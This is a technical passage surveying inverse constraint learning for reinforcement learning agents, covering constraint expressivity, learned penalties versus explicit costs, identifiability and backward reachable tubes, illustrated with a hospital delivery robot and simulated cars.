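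No single trajectory cost can replace this family of costs. Suppose a robot's worst 5% of runs may average at most 10 units. Robot A takes the muddy route and picks up 10 units every time, so its worst 5% average 10. Robot B picks up 20 units in 2.5% of its runs and nothing in the rest. Half of its worst 5% have 20 units and half have none, so they also average 10, and both robots comply.

Now let a third robot toss a coin before each run to decide whether to behave like A or B. It picks up 20 units in 1.25% of its runs, 10 units in 50% and nothing in the rest. Its worst 5% average

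$$\frac{1.25 \times 20 + 3.75 \times 10}{5} = 12.5,$$

which breaks the limit. Under any fixed trajectory cost, however, the third robot's expected cost is halfway between those of A and B. If both of them are within a budget, so is the third robot. A fixed cost and budget therefore cannot permit A and B while ruling out their mixture.

CoCoRL guarantees that an average of safe demonstrators is also safe, but the same example shows that this guarantee does not hold when the constraint limits the worst 5% of runs.

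Fixing $\nu$ in advance gives a constraint that is safe but can be too strict. With $\nu = 10$, robot A scores 10, but robot B scores 15 and fails. With $\nu = 0$, robot B scores 10 and robot A scores 200. To get the exact limit, a learner has to choose $\nu$ along with the policy, as in a constrained problem that *Saute RL* (2022) describes.

The policy also needs to know how much dirt the robot has picked up so far, since a risky shortcut may be acceptable on clean wheels but not on dirty ones. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) therefore includes a running total of the cost in the state.

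### What the robot could have done

The requirements so far depend on what happens in the robot's runs, but "the robot must always remain able to return to its dock" depends on what the robot could have done, whether or not it actually returns.

Suppose the robot leaves the building through a fire door, delivers a parcel in the courtyard and stops there. In one hospital the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The recorded run is the same in both hospitals, but the robot obeys the rule only in the first. A trajectory cost gives both runs the same value, so the designer cannot express the rule with one fixed cost for all hospitals.

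For a single hospital with a known map, the rule reduces to a forbidden set. The designer starts with the dock, adds every square from which one move leads to a square already in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining squares are forbidden. (If moves have uncertain results, the designer must also decide how likely a successful return has to be.)

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for rewards. They call requirements of this kind modal tasks and represent them with rewards that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward. But if the dependence on the transition probabilities makes a real difference, no single ordinary reward does so in every environment.

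One objection is that building a new reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in unknown environments. This objection is weaker for constraint inference, since many methods already assume a known model. If the robot's software calculated the feature "can reach the dock" from each new map, a feature constraint could express the rule in every environment, but the designer would have to think of that feature first.

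Another option is to change the language. Linear temporal logic describes only what happens in a run, but Skalse and Abate note that a related language, computation tree logic, can express what is possible from each point.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Subramani and colleagues make a broader comparison, covering 17 formalisms. In each formalism, an objective ranks all the policies in an environment. They compare whole rankings instead of best policies because training often fails to find the best policy, so an objective should also rank imperfect policies correctly. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, they prove whether the first can express every ranking that the second can.

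Six of the formalisms are especially relevant to constraints.

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The expected discounted sum of step rewards | Some rankings in which a tiny change of policy causes a jump in the score |
| Reward machine | The same, but step rewards also depend on an automaton's memory | The same |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a run satisfies a formula | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
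| Function of trajectories | The expected score of the whole run | Indifference between all policies above a threshold probability |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected discounted sum | Some rankings that a reward machine can express |
| Outer multi-objective reward | Any function of several expected discounted sums | Some rankings by strict priority between goals |

Markov rewards are near the bottom when these forms are ordered by what they can express. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. Functions of trajectories include both reward machines and temporal logic, and trajectory constraints similarly include cumulative constraints and formulas. The order is only partial, because reward machines, temporal logic and outer nonlinear rewards can each express something that the other two cannot.

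The jumps in the table matter for safety. If a robot runs forever and has a 0.1% chance of crossing mud at each step, it will almost certainly cross mud eventually, so its probability of satisfying "never cross mud" is zero. Reducing the chance per step to exactly zero raises that probability to one. With a cost of 1 per crossing and a discount factor of 0.9, the same change reduces the expected discounted cost only from 0.01 to 0. Over a very long run, a small budget on this cost is therefore a poor substitute for a ban, because a robot can stay within the budget and still be almost certain to cross mud.

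A constraint corresponds to a ranking in which all permitted policies tie and rank above every forbidden policy. A budget produces such a ranking by checking whether an expected total meets a threshold. Subramani and colleagues prove that functions of trajectories cannot express every such ranking, because they would reward a policy for going further beyond the threshold. A budget is a special case of a trajectory constraint only because trajectory constraints include a threshold.

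Maximising a reward within a budget ranks policies by their expected total reward and expected total cost. Skalse and Abate show that no single Markov reward produces this ranking, except in special cases such as a budget that every policy meets. An outer multi-objective reward can produce it, since its function of the two totals can rank policies first by whether their cost is within the budget and then by their reward.

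Subramani and colleagues show that outer multi-objective rewards are as expressive as arbitrary functions of a policy's distribution over runs. This result appears to contradict the wash-mat example, because it would mean that expected visits to each state and action contain all the necessary information about order.

This is because Subramani and colleagues consider only policies without memory. Two such policies with the same expected visits also produce the same distribution over runs. The wash-mat runs require memory, because the robot must make different choices on different visits to the same corridor. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that with memory, a reward machine can give different scores to two policies with identical expected visits. Their result also allows one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which would mean four million functions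 for a hospital map with 1,000 squares and four moves.

A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern also supports an objection to going beyond functions of trajectories at all. It shows that if preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, they amount to maximising the expected value of some function of the outcomes. With finitely many possible trajectories, any ranking of distributions over them that a function of trajectories cannot express must violate at least one of these axioms. One axiom, independence, requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that violate the axioms are reasonable.

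The limit on the worst 5% of runs violates independence, since robots A and B are equally acceptable but their mixture is not. This violation may be a reason to prefer a different rule, but institutions use such limits. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation. A learner that excluded such limits for violating independence could not represent a rule that people follow.

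Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. They did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise, so a designer cannot choose one from their ranking by expressiveness alone.

### Which policies budgets can separate

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, starts from finite lists of acceptable and unacceptable policies. The problem is to find one or more Markov rewards, each with a minimum expected total, such that every acceptable policy meets all the minimums and every unacceptable one misses at least one. A minimum on a reward is a maximum on the corresponding cost, so the result applies directly to cumulative constraints.

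Let $P_G$ and $P_B$ contain the occupancy measures of the acceptable and unacceptable policies. Suitable constraints exist if and only if

$$\mathrm{conv}(P_G) \cap P_B = \emptyset,$$

where $\mathrm{conv}(P_G)$ is the convex hull of $P_G$. As CoCoRL's guarantee implies, no budget that permits the acceptable policies can exclude a policy inside the hull. If an unacceptable policy lies outside, some budget separates it from all the acceptable policies. The number of constraints therefore never has to exceed the number of unacceptable policies.

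Suppose the hospital accepts a robot that always takes the grass route and one that always takes the paved route, but not one that tosses a coin to choose, because staff need to know where to expect the robot. The coin-tossing robot lies halfway between the other two, so no set of budgets can express this rule. No set of trajectory constraints can express it either, for the same reason as with the worst 5% of runs.

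A single constraint is enough only if the convex hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable policies do not intersect. Miura gives an example with two states and two actions, where the agent should choose a different action in each state. No single constraint works, because the average of the two acceptable policies coincides with a mixture of the two unacceptable ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of actions in a run is 10, and two constraints are enough if they require the second action to account for at least 2 and at most 8 of that total. A method that learns only one cost function, such as that of Gaurav and colleagues, could not represent this requirement.

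If all the listed policies are deterministic, suitable constraints exist provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. But the number of constraints could be very large, because the theorem guarantees only that one constraint per unacceptable policy is enough, and with ten states and four actions there are over a million deterministic policies. Miura notes that one constraint can often exclude several policies, but does not give an algorithm for finding the constraints.

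### More expressive forms fit more wrong rules

If form $X$ expresses at least as much as form $Y$, every explanation of the demonstrations in form $Y$ is also available in form $X$, usually along with many others. In the wash-mat example, the empty set is the only one of the 64 possible forbidden sets that still fits after one demonstration that visits the mud, then the mat, then the ward. It is the wrong answer because it forbids nothing.

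Trajectory constraints can express the right rule, but it is hard to identify from demonstrations. There are over a billion ways to divide the 31 runs with at most four trips into allowed and forbidden ones while permitting the demonstrated run, and only one of these is the wash-mat rule. Even demonstrations of all 16 runs that obey the rule would leave 32,768 possible divisions, because they would not show which of the other 15 runs are forbidden.

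The learner has to narrow down the candidate constraints using a known reward, labels for unsafe runs or a preference for simple rules. A designer who has good reason to expect a plain ban on mud can avoid most of this ambiguity by choosing a feature constraint. But if the actual rule is about the order of events, more demonstrations will not correct that choice. At best, the demonstrations will have a suspiciously low probability under the maximum entropy model for every ban that permits them. This suggests that the form is wrong but does not show which form would be right.

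## Whether a constraint differs from a learned penalty

Many methods for constraint inference train the policy only on a combined score, the reward minus a multiplier times the cost. Inverse reinforcement learning already infers rewards, so it might be able to learn this score directly, without separate methods for constraint inference. This shortcut works well on the task the expert demonstrated, but whether it works on a new task depends on how the designer uses the learned score there.

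### Three nested problems

Kim and colleagues write constraint inference as an optimisation with three levels:

$$\max_c\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_\pi\; \Bigl\{ \bigl[G(\pi_E) - \lambda J_c(\pi_E)\bigr] - \bigl[G(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

As before, $G$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $\pi_E$ the expert's policy. The innermost level finds the policy with the highest reward after the penalty, the middle level sets the multiplier, and the outermost level chooses the cost function. The expression in braces is the expert's penalised total minus the learner's. Since the learner could always copy the expert, the outer levels can raise this difference to at most zero, at which point no policy has a higher penalised total than the expert's.

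Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 on any run over mud or grass. With a multiplier of zero, the muddy route earns −3 and the expert's paved route −6, so the expert's total minus the best route's total is −3. With a multiplier of 3, the muddy route also totals −6 and the grass route −7, so the difference is zero. Rearranging the terms shows that the two inner levels solve a constrained problem whose budget is the expert's expected cost.

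Each new cost function requires a new multiplier, and each new multiplier requires a new policy, which makes training difficult. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the middle level is unnecessary because only the product $\lambda c$ affects the result. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner may use every non-negative multiple of each cost function, it can learn $\tilde c = \lambda c$ directly:

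$$\max_{\tilde c}\; \min_\pi\; \Bigl\{ \bigl[G(\pi_E) - J_{\tilde c}(\pi_E)\bigr] - \bigl[G(\pi) - J_{\tilde c}(\pi)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ in the three-level problem gives the two-level one, so the three-level optimum is at least as high. It cannot be higher, because every $\lambda c$ is already a cost function available to the two-level problem. The two problems therefore have the same optimum, and the two-level problem is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

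A network whose output lies between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues train, does not meet this condition. Without a multiplier, it could subtract at most 1 from the reward at each step, even if the forbidden behaviour earned much more than that.

### Testing the simpler method

Hugessen and colleagues train a policy and a cost network in alternation, much as Anwar and colleagues do. Their basic version limits the costs to between 0 and 20. The full version makes three changes:

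- It replaces the fixed limits with a network that outputs mostly positive values and a term that pushes the expert's costs towards zero.
- It estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, since the reward stays the same during training and the learned cost does not.
- It periodically resets the last layer of a network, because networks can become too attached to what they learned early in training.

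They tested both versions on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. The baselines were the three-level method of Anwar and colleagues and an adaptation of generative adversarial imitation learning. They measured the violation rate (the share of runs with at least one violation) and the feasible reward (the reward a run earns before its first violation).

Hugessen and colleagues summarised the results for all five robots with four statistics, including the mean and the median. The basic version of the simpler method had a significantly lower violation rate than the three-level method on three of the four. Its feasible rewards were generally higher, but not always significantly. The full version had significantly higher feasible rewards on all four and a significantly lower violation rate on three. The results for individual robots were less clear. On three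 robots, at least one version of the simpler method clearly earned more reward at a similar violation rate, and on the other two the results overlapped.

They also trained on demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the constraint. Earlier work had found three-level methods more robust to such data. In this test, on one robot, both the full version and the three-level method kept violations near zero. The full version earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%. The imitation baseline earned no feasible reward.

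Most of the full version's advantage over the basic one came from the first change. Separate networks and resets helped slightly when combined, but neither helped alone.

Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one used for the baselines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using two levels instead of three. The three-level method performed poorly when they combined it with their own algorithm, so they used an existing implementation instead. They conclude only that the simpler method can be competitive. It is certainly easier to set up, since they adjusted only the cost network's learning rate for each robot and tried two values.

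### When the rewards change

The experiments above trained and tested each policy on the same task. On a new task, a learned penalty can be too small. Suppose two routes earn 10 and 9, and experts take the route that earns 9 because the other is forbidden. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the forbidden route's total to 8.5, which explains the experts' choice. If the permitted route earns only 8 on the new task, an agent with this penalty switches to the forbidden route, while an agent with the constraint stays on the permitted one.

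The demonstrations only show that the penalty must be greater than 1. A penalty of 100 would explain them equally well and would have prevented the switch. But training stops changing the penalty once the learner behaves like the expert, which can happen long before the penalty is large enough for other tasks.

A penalty that matches a budget can also stop matching it when the routes change. When the hospital allowed an average of 2 units of dirt per run, the matching penalty was 0.5 per unit, which made the grass and paved routes equally good. Suppose building work lengthens the paved route from 6 to 8. With the old penalty, the grass route still totals 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6, so the robot takes it every time and brings in 4 units of dirt per run. The budget would still limit the robot to the grass route on half its runs, and the matching penalty would rise to 1 per unit.

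A fixed penalty would be the better description if the hospital were willing to accept some mud for a shorter trip. On the demonstrated task, a large enough penalty and a ban produce the same behaviour, so the demonstrations cannot show which one the hospital intends.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar warning for a learner that knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. If the learner ignores the constraints and learns a reward that already includes their penalties, that reward is not guaranteed to work with different dynamics or constraints.

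### Fewer samples, less safety

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two approaches in theory and in experiments. The simpler one, inverse reward correction, looks for a correction term $\Delta r$ that makes the expert optimal under the reward $r + \Delta r$. The other infers an explicit cost function.

They first calculate how many samples each approach needs if the learner may choose any state and action and observe the next state and the expert's action there. Many answers fit the same expert, so they measure accuracy as the distance $\varepsilon$ between the true set of answers and the estimated one. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$, the bounds are, up to logarithmic factors,

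$$\underbrace{\frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2}}_{\text{correction term}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2\, |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\, \varepsilon^2}}_{\text{cost function}},$$

where $\sigma$ depends on the sizes of the rewards and costs. The bound for the cost function has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that inferring a cost function always takes that many more samples.

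The difference arises because a cost function has to separate forbidden actions, which would earn more than the expert's choice, from merely unhelpful ones. The learner therefore has to estimate how much better or worse each action is than the expert's. This is hardest when the gap is small, and $\sigma$ grows as the gap shrinks.

The extra work helps on a new task. For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that any cost function that fits the original task keeps the agent away from every action that, in both the original and new environments, is forbidden and earns more than the expert's action. A correction term has no such guarantee. It fails when the new task raises the value of a forbidden action, relative to the permitted ones, by more than the margin that the correction left.

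In their numerical example, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 10, and the direct path leads through a forbidden cell. With a correction of −3 on that cell, the forbidden step is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.401, so the agent takes the detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are random. The forbidden step is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the agent crosses the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have caused this.

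The experiments follow the same pattern. In the original versions of four 7-by-7 grids, the correction terms converged faster than the cost functions. Yue and colleagues then raised the goal's reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the share of random moves from 5% to 10%. After these changes, the correction terms led to violations, while the cost functions led to policies with no violations and about the same reward as an expert. On a simulated two-legged robot, they made much smaller changes, raising all rewards by 10% and adding some noise to the observations, but the correction term still failed to prevent violations.

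A cost function has a smaller advantage when constraints are soft. On one grid, the correction term kept the agent within a small budget when the reward for reaching the goal was 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but not when it was 1.6 or more. The cost function was safe at every reward up to 2, the highest tested. But a cost function can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the true cost of a cell is 1, the budget is 0.8 and the learner infers a cost of 0.85, which is enough to rule out a path through the cell. If the step into the cell now succeeds only 90% of the time, the learner calculates an expected cost of 0.765 and permits the path, although the true expected cost is 0.9.

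Forbidding everything the expert did not do would be safe too, so Yue and colleagues also bound how far the agent can fall short of the best permitted policy when a cost function is transferred to a new environment. The bound is tighter when the learned cost is more accurate and the two environments are more similar.

### Using the same function in two ways

Hugessen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues agree that the simpler approach does well on the original task, but they disagree about transfer. According to Hugessen and colleagues, their learned function still transfers because it equals a constraint's cost function up to a scale factor, so a designer can put it into a new constrained problem and solve for a new multiplier. Yue and colleagues instead add the correction term to the new reward at its original size.

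This choice decides the outcome in the example with two routes. Suppose the designer treats 1.5 as the cost of the forbidden route and sets the budget to zero. When the permitted route's reward falls to 8, the multiplier rises above 4/3, so the penalty exceeds 2 and the agent stays on the permitted route. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore count against reusing a penalty at a fixed size, but they do not test what Hugessen and colleagues propose. Hugessen and colleagues ran no transfer experiments, so neither paper shows how well their proposal works.

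Their proposal also requires a learned function that can serve as a cost. A bonus of 1.5 on the permitted route would explain the experts' choice as well as a penalty on the forbidden one, but there would be no cost to limit. Penalties of 3 on the forbidden route and 1 on the permitted route would also explain it, because the forbidden route would total 7 and the permitted route 8, but a budget of zero would then rule out both. The full version of the simpler method makes such results less likely by keeping costs mostly positive and pushing the expert's costs towards zero. On the two-legged robot, Yue and colleagues used the basic version, which does not push the expert's costs towards zero.

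### Splitting a reward into a task and a constraint

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, did test this kind of reuse, and without a known reward. Their method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer an overall reward $r$, then splits it into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{constraint}}.$$

Any reward can be split into a task part and a constraint part in countless ways, so the designer has to specify which features the task part may use, such as the distance to the goal. Using only those features, the method looks for the task reward whose policy is as close as possible to the policy for the overall reward. The rest of the overall reward becomes the constraint part, and its negative is the cost function. For a new task, the designer supplies a new task reward and limits the cost to the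 highest value that occurs anywhere in the demonstrations. A new multiplier then enforces this limit.

Suppose the overall reward for the delivery robot subtracts 1 for each unit of distance and 10 for each muddy square. If the task part may depend only on distance, the method can assign the distance penalty to the task and the mud penalty to the constraint. If the task part may also depend on the type of ground, it can account for both penalties, leaving nothing for the constraint. If it may not depend on distance, the constraint part has to account for distance as well, and the robot may treat a long route to another ward as a violation. The designer therefore needs to know which features the task reward depends on, but not the reward itself.

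Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: carrying an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°, moving along a wall at a set distance, and wiping a curved surface with enough pressure. Each task had 32 demonstrations, all from policies trained with the true constraint. The tests used new objects, walls and surfaces.

The method had the lowest violation rate on all three tasks and succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs when carrying objects. With new objects, it led the next-best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%, even though that method received a task reward in advance. Several baselines had performed similarly to one another with the original object and familiar start and goal positions, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues attribute this drop to parts of the original task remaining in the baselines' constraints.

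A separate test in 100 simulated goal-reaching environments supports this explanation. The constraint part from the new method had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the baselines' constraints correlated strongly with it. A constraint that contains part of the old task can pull the agent towards the old goal or keep it away from the new one.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm to carry a bar-shaped object, then had it carry a T-shaped one under the same learned constraint. The arm carried the new object without large tilts, but they present this only as a qualitative demonstration. All these tests changed the surroundings more than the task's purpose, which was always to reach a goal.

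### Policies without an explicit constraint

Some methods have no separate constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, for example, combines the task's reward and the penalty for unfamiliar states into a single value for each action. This combined value may be enough for the hospital if its robot will always make the same deliveries in the same building.

However, a single value for each action makes the policy hard to inspect. If turning onto the grass has a low value, a hospital manager cannot tell whether that reflects danger or merely a slower route. With a separate cost function, the manager could look up the cost of grass or map the costs across the grounds, as Yue and colleagues do for their grids. A cost function represented by a neural network with hundreds of inputs is harder to examine this way, but its designer can still test it on chosen situations without running the robot.

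The simpler method of Hugessen and colleagues keeps this advantage. It removes the multiplier but still produces a separate cost network, because the reward is known and stays outside the network. If the learner had to infer the whole reward, speed and safety would be mixed again, and the designer would have to separate them as Jang and colleagues do.

Reuse is also harder without an explicit cost function. The value of turning left at the chapel depends on where the robot is going, so a new ward requires new values. The learner could keep its measure of how familiar each state is, but every corridor on the way to the new ward would score as unfamiliar, whether or not the hospital allows robots there. With an explicit cost function, the designer can also check the plans of a different robot or a policy from another supplier. If the manager finds a mistake in the function, such as a ban on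 gravel paths, the designer can correct that one cost and retrain the policy. In a table of action values, the same mistake would affect the value of every action that could lead to gravel.

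## What demonstrations can and cannot identify

The delivery robot stayed on pavement in all ten runs, which is consistent with a ban on mud and grass, a ban on all unpaved ground, or a ban on everything west of the chapel. Liu and colleagues call constraint inference an ill-posed problem because the data do not determine a unique answer. In their illustration, an agent detours around a barrier in the middle of a grid. Further barriers in the top and bottom rows would hardly change its route, so the demonstrations cannot show whether those barriers exist.

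### Constraints that leave no trace

Suppose there is also a gravel path of length 12 to the ward, and the learner wants to know whether the hospital allows the robot on gravel. A robot that always takes the shortest permitted route would never use this path, so its runs would be the same either way.

Under the maximum entropy model, paved runs are weak evidence that gravel is forbidden, because the agent sometimes takes a worse route if it is allowed. With $\beta = 1$ and both mud and grass forbidden, a robot that was allowed on gravel would use the gravel path about once in 400 runs. If the probability of a gravel ban starts at 50%, ten paved runs raise it to only 50.6%. Reaching 95% would take about 1,200 paved runs, or about 480,000 if the robot followed its reward more closely, with $\beta = 2$.

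Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out which actions must have a cost. They compare the reward from taking an action once and then following the expert's policy with the reward from following the expert's policy throughout. The difference is the action's advantage. A cost function belongs to their set of answers if it meets three conditions:

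| Action | Expected total cost, compared with following the expert |
|---|---|
| The expert takes it | The same |
| The expert never takes it, although its advantage is positive | Higher |
| The expert never takes it, and its advantage is zero or negative | No higher |

The muddy route has an advantage of 3 for the robot, the grass route 2 and the gravel path −6. Mud and grass must therefore have a cost. A cost on gravel would fit the demonstrations equally well, but gravel gets none because of a choice to look for the smallest constraint.

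This decision affected the results of their experiments on four small grids. On two of them, the overlap between the inferred and true constraints levelled off short of a perfect match, because the method found the constraints that kept the expert from earning more reward but missed others that made no difference to the expert's best route.

### The smallest constraint or the most cautious one

One way to choose among the constraints that fit the demonstrations is to take the smallest, which forbids only what is necessary to explain them. Scobee and Sastry's greedy procedure aims for this by stopping when adding another constraint would improve the fit too little. The most cautious choice is to forbid everything the demonstrations do not show to be safe. CoCoRL does this for expected costs by rejecting every policy outside the convex hull.

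The smallest constraint may permit something that is actually forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's procedure, for example, missed the ban on the diagonal move. If the inferred constraint left out the ban on gravel, the hospital's robot would probably go onto the gravel as soon as it had to collect a parcel from a shed on the gravel path.

The most cautious constraint may forbid something harmless. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes a simulation in which a simple robot had to get past a circular obstacle. The demonstrations all stayed fairly close to the obstacle. The learned constraint correctly covered the obstacle but also covered the open space further out, where no demonstration had gone.

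People are likely to notice a robot that refuses to use a good path, and they can then correct the constraint. They may notice a missing constraint only after the robot does something the constraint would have forbidden. This favours caution where a violation would be serious, as long as the robot can still do its job.

### Several tasks under one constraint

A new task can provide the missing evidence. Suppose the robot also delivers to a kiosk, which is 3 units away by gravel and 7 by pavement. If it takes the gravel, gravel is permitted. If it takes the pavement, that single run raises the probability of a ban on gravel from 50% to 98% under the maximum entropy model with $\beta = 1$. Even 1,200 runs to the ward could not raise it that far. But the new task only helps if a ban could change the robot's route. Deliveries to ten more wards along paved paths would provide no evidence about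 gravel.

Kim and colleagues built their method around this idea. Each of $K$ tasks has its own known reward and its own expert, but all the experts respect the same constraint. With $G_k$ for the expected total reward on task $k$, the learner looks for one policy per task that solves

$$\min_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_K} \sum_{k=1}^K \bigl[G_k(\pi_k^E) - G_k(\pi_k)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_c \sum_{k=1}^K \bigl[J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_k^E)\bigr] \le 0.$$

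The method treats this as a two-player game. One player chooses the cost function that penalises the learner's policies most, relative to the experts', across all the tasks. The other finds the best policy for each task under that cost function. A constraint that explains one task by forbidding everything absent from its demonstrations scores poorly if experts on other tasks do some of those things.

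Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) adopt this formulation in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, partly because it guarantees performance and safety. If the learner solves the problem exactly and the true cost function is one of the candidates, the learner's policies have no higher total cost than the experts' under the true cost function, because this holds under every candidate. They also earn at least as much total reward, because the experts' own policies satisfy the condition and the learner could have chosen them.

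This argument requires only that the learner do no worse than the experts whichever candidate cost function is true, so the learner need not identify the true one. It applies to total cost across tasks, so a learner could exceed the experts' cost on one task and offset the excess with a lower cost on another. That cannot happen with a hard constraint, because costs are never negative and the experts' costs are all zero.

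### A probability for every constraint

A Bayesian learner gives each candidate constraint a probability instead of choosing one. It multiplies each constraint's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that constraint, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Liu and colleagues list one such method, by Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, for environments with finitely many states and demonstrations that cover only part of them.

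Suppose that in the hospital, mud and grass may each be forbidden or permitted, and that all four combinations have equal prior probability. The maximum entropy model with $\beta = 1$ then gives the following posterior probabilities.

| Forbidden | After one paved run | After two paved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Mud only | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| Grass only | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Mud and grass | 83.2% | 98.3% |

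After one run, the rows that include grass add up to an 87% probability that grass is forbidden, and after two runs they add up to 98.5%. The designer can use these probabilities to set how cautious the robot is, for example by allowing it only on ground with less than a 5% probability of being forbidden. Raising that limit makes the robot less cautious and brings it closer to following the smallest constraint that fits.

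The probabilities also show where the demonstrations are uninformative. After ten runs to the ward, the probability for gravel would be 50.6%, almost where it started. That figure comes from the prior, so a designer who had started at 10% would end up close to 10%, and the robot's behaviour on gravel would depend on the designer's guess.

### States from which failure is inevitable

Even with unlimited demonstrations, a learner faces an ambiguity caused by the dynamics. For example, a car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from a wall, it has not hit the wall yet, but it will, whatever the driver does.

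Qadri and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as touching the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which failure is inevitable:

$$\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F}) = \{\, s : \text{whatever the policy, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{F} \,\}.$$

Without disturbances (outside influences on the motion, such as wind), the tube for the car contains every state in which the distance $d$ to the wall is less than $v^2/10$. The failure set is part of the tube, since a car that has already hit the wall cannot avoid hitting it.

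An expert who avoids the failure set has the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. An expert who never enters the failure set can never enter the tube, because from there it would have to fail. An expert who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. Demonstrations therefore cannot show which set the expert had in mind.

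In the hospital example, a robot that enters the narrow passage can't avoid the mud square, so the passage is part of the mud square's backward reachable tube. The robot's runs avoided both, so they could not show which of the two was forbidden.

Qadri and colleagues then show that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' method returns the tube. In its first round, the learner has no constraint and behaves randomly enough to visit every state. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. If $\rho(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$, the best possible classifier is

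$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

A state the learner visits twice as often as the expert gets a cost of about 0.69, and a state the expert never visits gets an infinite cost. If the expert also behaves randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube, the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube.

Any set that contains the wall and lies within the tube would explain the expert's behavior equally well. The classifier cautiously forbids every state the expert never visits, so it returns the largest of these sets. With limited data, it may also forbid safe states that no demonstration reached. Using several tasks reduces this problem because the experts only have to cover the safe states collectively.

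The proof also assumes that the expert never enters the tube, but the tube is defined for the worst possible disturbance. If the wind was mild during the demonstrations, an expert could have passed through a state in the tube unharmed.

### The experiment with two cars

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to get past a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading, and its base forward speed was 0.6. An agile version could raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5 radians per unit of time. For a less agile version, both limits were 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

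The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away against the strongest push. The less agile car could reverse at only 0.1, so a push could carry it into the obstacle even while it was reversing.

For each car, the researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' method on these demonstrations and separately calculated the true tubes from the known obstacle and dynamics, on a grid of eight million states.

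The less agile car had a larger tube, and for both cars the inferred constraint looked similar to the tube. Most errors were in places that few demonstrations covered. The evidence for this similarity is mainly visual, because the paper's accuracy scores compare the inferred constraints with the obstacle rather than the tube.

The experiment also suggests why earlier studies seemed to recover the failure set. They often used agile systems, which can turn or stop almost instantly, so the tube is hardly larger than the failure set.

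### Transfer to different dynamics

A learned tube depends on the brakes of the car used in the demonstrations. The table lists three cars and the distance within which each can no longer avoid a crash.

| Speed | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| 20 m/s | 80 m | 40 m | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 180 m | 90 m | 45 m |

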